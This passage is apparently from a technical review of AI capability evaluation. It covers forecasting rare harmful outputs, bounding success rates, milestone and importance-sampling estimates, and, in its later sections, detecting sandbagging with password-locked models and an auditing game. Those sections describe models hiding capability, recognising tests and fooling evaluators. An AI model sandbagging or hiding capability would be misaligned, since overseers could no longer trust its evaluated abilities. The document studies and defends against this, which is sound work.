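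Faulty tests can distort an evaluator's own scores too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, though their results were similar without those tasks. If wrong solutions to a task pass 1% of the time, 250 wrong solutions have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success, so an evaluator who plans to make thousands of attempts should inspect a sample of the successes by hand. Tests can also be too strict. In Brown and colleagues' competition programming set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

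### From repeated attempts to many different prompts

Real users send different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, predict what will happen when a model receives 100,000 different queries, using results from 1,000. Their examples include a model giving instructions for making dangerous substances. These forecasts concern what a model does as well as what it can do, since a model that refuses nearly every time may still be able to answer.

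For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to that query shows the behaviour in question. This gives information even when the evaluator never sees a failure, because a query that produces harmful instructions 1% of the time is closer to failing than one that does so once in a billion responses. They then convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

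score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 for one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.

The method takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and plots each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It fits a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, and extends the line to rarer queries. To forecast the highest score among n queries, the evaluator sets the share to 1/n, which gives

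forecast score = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose the fitted line for 1,000 queries rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity. The first two rows below are within the evaluator's data and the rest are forecasts.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
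| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

The worst query in the evaluation leads to harm about 1% of the time, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 19%. With only ten points, the slope could easily be off by a third, which would put the forecast anywhere from 10% to 31%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel with a loose analogy to how models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

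They tested this on 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. For each query, they measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

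| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most forecasts were therefore usable, but a minority were too far off to use, and the method gives no interval that would let an evaluator tell them apart. The mean error fell with more data, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

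The errors were much smaller in a more realistic test, where the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. The mean error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were larger. However, this sampling takes at least 100 responses per query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate very small probabilities and suggests using its estimates as inputs to these forecasts.

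Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets a single response. That chance can be high even if no query is risky by itself. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.001%, the chance is 63%, the same as for 100,000 attempts at one task with that success rate.

### What has to stay the same

The forecast assumes that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how a forecast can fail even if the users don't change. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million reliably makes a model misbehave. An evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. The ten highest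 evaluation scores then come only from ordinary prompts, and no line fitted to them can account for the rare ones.

They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though they had split the prompts at random and extrapolated only about eightfold. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis explains both results. Random noise in the highest scores tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high, while a rare kind of prompt or a tail that bends upward makes the forecast too low. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the forecast will err toward overestimating the risk.

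A test that a forecast passes may also be easier than it looks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports good results from extreme-value forecasts on 7,725 harmful queries, using 30% for evaluation and the other 70% to represent deployment. But the queries consist of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If individual paraphrases were assigned at random, as the description suggests, nearly every original has paraphrases in both sets, so the deployment set contains almost nothing new.

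The assumption of a constant distribution fails when users adapt. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments wrote their queries without seeing any responses. A real attacker reads a refusal and changes the next prompt, and so moves towards the rare successful queries much faster than random sampling would. Kazdan and colleagues' method also assumes independent attempts, and it explicitly excludes attackers who learn from earlier ones. Neither forecast is therefore an upper limit for users who adapt.

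Attackers also share queries that work. In the example with 100,000 queries, the worst one has an elicitation probability of 19% and would appear about once. If someone posts it online and 1,000 people send it, it will produce about 190 harmful responses. A forecast of total harmful responses based on the original distribution would then be far too low, even though the forecast of the worst query would still be correct.

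An evaluator can instead search for the worst prompts, as an adaptive attacker would. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this finds failures but doesn't show how probable they are under any distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up prompts too rare to matter in practice and can also miss ones that attackers find. A search is still the better guide to what a determined attacker might find, because that attacker is searching too. Forecasts from a sample are better suited to ordinary users, and Jones and colleagues suggest updating them from live traffic after release, which would catch some changes in what users send.

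## Estimating success rates when every run fails

To predict the result of many attempts, an evaluator needs some successes in their own sample, or at least measurable probabilities of success, and a dangerous task may produce neither. If the model fails all 100 runs of a task, the evaluator can put an upper bound on its success rate. To learn more, they have to help the model through the hard parts and then lower the estimate to account for the help.

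### The bound from failures alone

The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which the chance that all n independent runs fail, (1 − p)^n, drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. The exact bound is 2.95% after 100 failures and 26% after 10, where the approximation gives a slightly high 30%. For 97.5% confidence, 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the exact formula and the approximation becomes 3.7/n.

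The formula also helps with planning. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies it to small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing. If 7 patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. To conclude with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs 2,995 runs without a success. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, that would cost about $30,000 for a single task, and a bound of one in a million would cost about $30 million.

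The usual standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), is useless here because it is zero when the observed rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either the Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After 20 failures, both give a 95% interval that ends at 16%. The earlier upper-bound formula gives 14% because it leaves 5% of the probability above the bound, while a two-sided interval leaves 2.5%.

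Failures alone don't determine how far the true rate is below the bound, so the estimate also depends on the evaluator's starting assumption. If the evaluator starts by assuming all rates are equally likely, the average estimate after 100 failures is about 1%. If they start from the beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 1, which puts more weight on very low rates, the average estimate after the same 100 failures is about 0.1%.

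The bound also leaves open a high chance of success over repeated attempts. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. After 100 failures, an evaluator therefore can't rule out with 95% confidence that a user who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once.

Pooling tasks tightens the upper bound on the average success rate, but not on the rate for any one task. Ten failures on each of ten tasks give an upper bound of 3% for the average and 26% for each task. Both bounds assume that the runs are independent. If the same broken tool caused all 100 failures, they are about as informative as one failure.

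### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating a model's success rate by giving it help and then adjusting the estimate to account for that help. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests both.

One method uses milestones, which are points that mark partial progress through a task. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already done, and measures how often it reaches the next milestone. The estimate for the whole task is the product:

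P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given milestone 1) × …

Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each one 5% of the time, so it completes the task in one of every 400 runs on average. With 100 full runs, the evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and only about five runs reach the second stage. If the evaluator instead runs each stage separately 100 times, they should see about five successes at each, and the chance of seeing none at one or both stages is about 1%. The standard error of the estimated success rate for the full task falls from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16. Both approaches use a similar amount of compute, because each stage is only part of the task.

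Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task into milestones never increases the variance of the estimate if each stage is run as many times as the full task would be. Their proof drops some small terms from the variance of a product, but the conclusion still holds with those terms included.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which doesn't require the evaluator to choose the stages in advance. The evaluator scores many random samples by how close they come to the rare event, discards the lowest-scoring ones and copies the rest. They then vary the copies at random, keeping their scores above the current threshold, and repeat with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold, so if half the samples pass at each of ten thresholds, the estimate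 is 1 in 1,024.

This works only with a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event. For many agent tasks, the only obvious score is whether the agent succeeded. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that such a score cannot guide a search before the first success.

Milestones have a different weakness. The product counts only successes that go through the milestones in the prescribed order. Suppose a model completes a task in the expected way 10% of the time and in some other way 15% of the time. The true success rate is 25%, but as the evaluator adds runs, the milestone estimate approaches 10% and its interval narrows around that wrong value. This error is dangerous in a safety evaluation because it understates what the model can do.

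### How milestone estimates compare with full runs

Højmark and colleagues measured this bias using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten short tasks, such as doing calculations in Python and searching through folders of puzzles. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting each later stage from a state the agent had reached itself. They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the correct value at every milestone, in the right order, which is what the method assumes. Outcome grading required only a correct final answer. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is for the expert method, explained below.

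| Task | Full runs, outcome grading | Full runs, strict grading | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96 | 96 | 95.2 (96.6) | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 95 | 73 | 76.9 (84.4) | 5.5 |
| Freon volume | 91 | 58 | 55.6 (64.9) | 0.2 |
| Scavenger hunt | 79 | 46 | 39.2 (47.7) | 0.4 |
| Collatz sequence | 76 | 72 | 66.6 (75.3) | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 48 | 38 | 31.7 (39.8) | 1.7 |
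| Debugging | 40 | 30 | 36.4 (45.2) | 5.0 |
| Fibonacci | 29 | 27 | 24.8 (32.8) | 1.7 |
| Marathon pace | 25 | 20 | 17.6 (23.2) | under 0.1 |
| Script editing | 3 | 1 | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.8 |

Under strict grading, the success rate of the full runs was outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, the success rate was above the interval on seven tasks and higher than the milestone estimate on all ten.

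Two of the seven misses, on the Collatz and marathon tasks, could easily be chance, since they are under 2 points and the full runs have a standard error of about 4 points. Others are too large to be chance. On the freon task, the milestone estimate implies odds of success of about 1.25 to 1, while the full runs give odds of about 10 to 1. The grading may explain part of this gap, because a model failed a milestone if it did the step correctly but did not submit the result.

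The researchers chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours the method. They expect a larger bias on open-ended work, such as debugging a large program whose faults can be fixed in any order. The model also succeeded at least 25% of the time on nine of the ten tasks, whereas evaluators need milestones mainly when success is very rare. The test is therefore good evidence that other routes cause bias, but weak evidence of how large the bias is on very hard tasks.

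Another problem is that the choice of starting state can change an estimate about fortyfold, as it did on script editing, the one hard task. Only a few runs passed the first milestone, mostly with poor solutions. Starting every second-stage run from one of those solutions gave an estimate of 0.1%, while starting from a solution written by a person gave 4.3%. The full runs gave 1% under strict grading, but that was one success in 100 runs, too few runs to tell which starting state was better.

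### Discounting an expert's choices

If the agent never passes a milestone, Phuong and colleagues bring in a human expert. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and the software sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

The method discounts this help by multiplying the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i+1)) whenever the expert picks the i-th continuation. The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These factors sum to 1 over an infinite list, so they form a probability distribution over positions. Equivalently, each choice counts as log₂(i(i+1)) bits of information, and each bit halves the estimate.

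The method can underestimate the success rate because it halves its estimate at each step even when the expert accepts the model's first continuation. Suppose a task takes six steps and 99% of the model's continuations make progress at each step. Without help, the model would complete the task about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). An expert would almost always accept the first continuation, so the method would estimate a success rate of (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

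The correct discount comes from importance sampling. The evaluator samples from a process q that produces the event often, then weights each result x by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original process p divided by its probability under q. Suppose a model chooses the right action 2% of the time, and help raises this to 50%. Each success gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Half of the helped runs succeed, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.04 = 2%, which is the unaided rate.

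The weight for expert help should depend on how much the expert changes what the model does. If 99% of continuations are useful and the expert picks one of those at random, each useful continuation becomes only 1/0.99 times as probable as before, so the correct weight is 0.99, not 1/2. If only 1% are useful, and the expert can look at enough continuations to find one, the weight is 0.01. A continuation's position in a list is a poor substitute for the share of continuations that are useful. If only one continuation in 16 is useful and it happens to be at the top of the list, the method multiplies by 1/2 instead of 1/16, so the discount is too small.

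Højmark and colleagues tried the expert method on the same ten tasks, with 16 continuations per step. Its estimates were below the outcome rate on every task, usually by a wide margin, and had little relation to task difficulty. The estimate for script editing, which the model completed 3% of the time, was higher than those for the freon, scavenger and doubling tasks, which it completed 79% to 96% of the time. The doubling task has eight milestones, and its estimate of 0.4% is about what eight first choices would give (1/256).

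Each task had only three expert-guided runs, so the individual figures are rough. But the estimates were far too low even though the researchers left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised them.

No conversion from bits to success rates can fully fix the method, because the same number of bits can correspond to very different success rates. Suppose an evaluator adds a trivial last step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world". The success rate hardly changes, but the expert has to approve one more continuation, which adds at least one bit. With enough trivial steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one, even though its success rate is still much higher.

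A better approach is to have the expert count how many of the N continuations would make progress and use that share as the success rate for the step. With ten continuations per step, this came within 10 percentage points of the strict success rate on eight of the ten tasks, but on the freon task it gave 24% instead of 58%. The estimate can be too low because it treats every unhelpful continuation as fatal, although models often recover from mistakes. It can also be too high, since the expert picks the best continuation at each step, which probably makes later steps easier than they would be without help.

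### Importance sampling with an altered model

Yang and colleagues apply importance sampling directly. They adjust a model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, sample from the altered model, and multiply each success by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of the whole output y under the original and altered models. They can calculate both probabilities exactly from the models, which nobody can do for a human expert's choices.

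The weights can become unstable for long outputs, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the altered model does, the output's weight is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. One such sample can dominate the estimate. If the altered model hardly ever produces some kind of success, most estimates will miss that kind, and an occasional one will be far too high. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far the altered model moves from the original, and adjust the limit during training according to how uneven the weights are.

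They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the most easily checked events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is small for events that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. But these events are properties of short texts from small models, such as whether certain tokens appear. An agent that works for hours produces far longer outputs, so the weights would be much harder to keep stable.

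### What ten failures at each milestone can certify

Milestones can also yield no successes. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, and each model failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can certify from such a record about a user who keeps trying.

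At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures rule out any combination of milestone success rates under which all forty had less than a 2.5% chance of occurring. Among the remaining combinations, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when each has a success rate of 8.8%, since 0.912⁴⁰ is 2.5%. The upper bound for one complete try is therefore 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task would give a much weaker bound of 8.8%. Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian bound of just under 1 in 2,700 for the same record, but Bayesian and confidence bounds aren't directly comparable.

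The risk over many attempts depends on what a failure costs the agent. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives B − 3 possible positions, each with a probability of at most 0.088⁴. Adding these up gives

completion risk ≤ (B − 3) × 0.088⁴

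With the unrounded rate, this stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The sum slightly overestimates the risk because it counts some starting positions that the agent can't be in. A computer-assisted proof that checks all plausible combinations of success rates extends the limit to 185 attempts. At 186 attempts, the risk with equal success rates is slightly above 1%.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same forty failures are therefore enough to bound the completion risk at 1% for at most 10 attempts.

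The difference grows quickly with more evidence. The table shows how many attempts a record with no successes can certify at the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence. The first column of results uses the simple formula, not the computer-assisted proof.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts if failure erases progress | Attempts if the agent keeps progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
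| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

An evaluator should fix the number of runs before starting, because choosing when to stop based on the results invalidates the confidence level. The rule also gives no bound on the success rate if even one run succeeds.

For most computer tasks, it seems safer to assume that the agent keeps its progress. To test milestones, the evaluator must be able to start an agent from a saved state. A user with similar software can probably save the agent's files after each success and return to them after each failure. Progress is more likely to disappear when someone else controls the target, for example when a company notices an attack and changes its passwords. In many real tasks, only some progress survives a failure.

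The table also gives a reason to be suspicious of very strong certificates. With ten failures at each milestone, going from four milestones to six takes 20 more runs and raises the limit from 169 attempts to 222,455 if failures erase progress. Dividing a task into more stages would normally make each stage easier, so a record with no successes should become less likely. If the model still fails every stage, it may lack the skills, or the prepared states may be faulty.

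### Whether prepared states represent deployment

All these certificates assume that, after any history of attempts in deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the evaluation doesn't test it. The certificates also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or finish by another route, an assumption that failed in several of Højmark and colleagues' comparisons.

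The transport assumption can fail in several ways. An agent that reached a milestone by itself may have useful notes or know how its own files work, while an agent in a prepared state has to understand someone else's work. An agent may also learn from failed attempts, so its tenth try at a milestone is better than its first. This improvement wouldn't show up in ten separate runs from the same prepared state. A model that recognises a prepared state as a test might deliberately fail there and succeed elsewhere.

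The assumption can also fail when all attempts depend on the same hidden cause, such as a flaw that only some target systems have. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate this with a two-milestone task and an agent that keeps its progress. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns every attempt succeeds, and in the rest every attempt fails. An evaluator who sets up a fresh campaign for each test run will measure a 5% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25% chance of completing the task in two attempts. The true chance is 5%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

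The same cause would invalidate the calculation for four milestones. If it alone determined the result, forty failures in fresh campaigns would still allow a completion probability as high as 8.8%, not 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task give the same bound. The extra precision from milestones therefore depends on the assumption that passing one milestone is not evidence of a hidden advantage at the next, even if the average success rate at each milestone is right.

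Starting later stages from states that the agent reached itself can help, because those states may preserve the hidden cause. If the agent got through the first stage because the target had a particular flaw, a saved copy of the target will still have that flaw. But this requires at least one success at the earlier stage. Without one, a person has to write the starting state and may leave the cause out.

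An evaluator can partly check the assumption on an easier version of the task, where the model sometimes succeeds. They can compare the product of the stage success rates with the success rate of full runs, as Højmark and colleagues did. They can also give hints during the first stage only, let the model continue from the state it reaches, and compare its later success with its success from the prepared state. If it passes the second stage in 15 of 30 runs from its own states but in only 3 of 30 from the prepared one, failures from the prepared state can't support a certificate. Agreement on the easier version is some evidence for the assumption, but the assumption might still fail on the hard version. An evaluator should therefore report the bound from full runs next to the bound from milestones, and explain which assumptions make the milestone bound so much lower.

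## Using fine-tuning to find what a model withholds

The methods described so far mostly assume that the model is trying. If it is sandbagging, an amplification factor learned from cooperative models can be badly wrong. Suppose a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by 6 on models that try. A new model could succeed 40% of the time with the standard scaffold, but it deliberately scores 5%. Applying the factor to 5% predicts a 24% success rate with the better scaffold, when the model could actually reach 80%.

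The estimate also needs a second factor, for withheld effort. For a model that scores 5% but could score 40%, this factor is about 13 in odds. Evaluators can't estimate it from cooperative models, because for them it is 1. Measuring the scaffold's effect on the new model doesn't help either, because if the model aims for 5% whatever tools it has, the measured factor is 1 and the scaffold looks useless. Discounting the score for hints fails in the same way. If the model also scores 5% with hints that normally multiply the odds by 4, the evaluator will put its unaided success rate at 1.3%.

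In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier models already have many of the abilities that sandbagging requires, such as recognising tests and adjusting their performance to resemble a weaker system. A developer could also train a model to fool evaluators, or try to remove a dangerous skill and accidentally hide it instead.

Researchers usually address withholding by fine-tuning the model on the task, so that training rewards good performance directly. To measure how well this works, they need models whose hidden capability they already know.

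### Models with a planted hidden capability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password shows what the model can really do. Researchers can then try to raise its score without the password and calculate how much of the gap they closed:

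share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 46% after elicitation, the share recovered is 90%.

On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Doing so on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learns more from a complete solution than from a single answer letter. Training on one subject also carried over to others, even when each subject had its own password.

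Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability, however many demonstrations the researchers used. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

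Reinforcement learning without demonstrations, which rewarded the locked model's own correct answers, recovered most of the hidden performance on programming. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward, and it failed when the locked model wrote random text, because there was nothing to reinforce.

These models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The researchers added the lock to a finished model, which may have made it easy to undo. To check this, they trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock. That is still a small amount, but this was a toy task, and a real model could underperform for much more complicated reasons than a missing password.

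*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, which had extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing while it is locked. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, failed. The results favour fine-tuning and show that success with prompts on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence about longer tasks.

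### An auditing game with five models

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were locked. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could identify locked models without being told which they were.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. They trained two of the models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the trigger had to raise each model's score by at least 10 points on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag, but two behaved oddly in ways the red team expected to look suspicious, and the third was a small model padded with inactive layers to make it look larger.

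A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which those models underperformed. To win, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each honest one, with understandable evidence for each accusation. The team knew nothing about how the red team had made the models, but could compare each one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be honest. The last two columns show the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

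| Model | What it was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

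In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They were right about only one model, Oak, and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The probabilities they gave may exaggerate their real suspicions, because they had to give confident answers to win.

Most of the blue team's mistakes came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpectedly large performance gains. Honest models often gained as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes from irrelevant text, and Cedar gained less than Yew. The prompts that helped also varied among honest models, so comparison with the small reference model was misleading. Tests of internal activity correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging, but they were also set off by Baobab's double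 negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had up to 80 more hours and could train the models. For each test, they took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. This raised Cedar's score above its score with the trigger on every test where they tried it. They were now right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak, because they ran out of time before training it on the hacking challenges.

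After the game, the researchers gave Oak the same training on those challenges, and its score rose by 35 points. The trigger had raised it by only 13 points, so by the formula above the training recovered about 270% of the hidden capability. Part of the excess may be luck from keeping the best version. With 78 challenges, each version's score would have a standard error of up to 5.7 points if it attempted each challenge once, so luck probably doesn't explain all 22 extra points. The demonstration may have improved Oak's use of its tools as well as removing the sandbagging. Someone who can fine-tune Oak gets the full improvement, so the 35-point gain is the better starting point for estimating what that person could do, but it would greatly overstate how much Oak had been withholding.

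Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on part of a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win or draw by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

Such gains make fine-tuning a poor detector of sandbagging. If 1 model in 100 sandbags, and training raises the scores of all sandbagging models and 30% of honest ones by 10 points, only about 3% of the models that improve are sandbagging. (These rates are invented. Taylor and colleagues had ten test models, including five from a trial game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate real rates.)

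False alarms matter much less for a capability estimate, because the evaluator wants the higher score whether the model was withholding effort or using its abilities badly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, even when evaluators can't tell whether there was any. The tic-tac-toe result is an exception because the demonstration supplied the answer.

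Training on a different task was less dependable. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely raised its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden capability from either, and most scores fell. Earlier researchers had some success with this, often using data closer to the tests. If a model might be sandbagging, its score after being trained never to refuse is therefore not a safe upper bound on its capabilities.

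### Changing the model's internal activity

Two 2026 preprints try to recover hidden capability by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Le and colleagues recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, where steering had failed, they recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. Their method did not work on circuit-broken models.

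The method needs a few examples of the model performing without sandbagging. Researchers who password-locked the model themselves can produce these by using the password, but an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model may have none. Whether the adjustment works also depends on how the sandbagging arose. An adjustment derived from models told to underperform did not work on models trained to underperform.

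In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off a few internal components whose activity differed depending on whether a model was told to answer correctly or wrongly. In all 16 combinations of four models and four selection methods, this recovered more accuracy than switching off random components did on average. When models were told to answer correctly, it lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

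Both methods are promising because they don't change the model's weights, so they are less likely than training to teach it something new. But the results come from artificial sandbagging, and a model instructed to answer wrongly is a weak substitute for one that underperforms without being told to. Some test models also partly resist elicitation by further training, as Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

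### Was the skill revealed or taught?

It matters whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it, because almost anyone with access to fine-tuning can unlock an existing skill with a few examples, while teaching a new one takes more data and expertise. Evaluators can look for evidence of which happened by comparing the gain in performance with the amount of information the training supplied.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits that information by training only a small, random selection of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. If each parameter stores 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits. It seems unlikely that so little information could teach a complicated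 skill from nothing, so the model probably already had most of the skill. The paper describes this only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

An evaluator can calculate the number of bits a model absorbs, as Donoway and colleagues measure it, from an ordinary training run. Suppose the evaluator trains two models on the same 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, which gives an error of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.5 bits. The table gives the average error, in bits, before the model trains on each question.

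| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 11 to 100 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 101 to 500 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New questions, after training | 0.5 | 0.5 |

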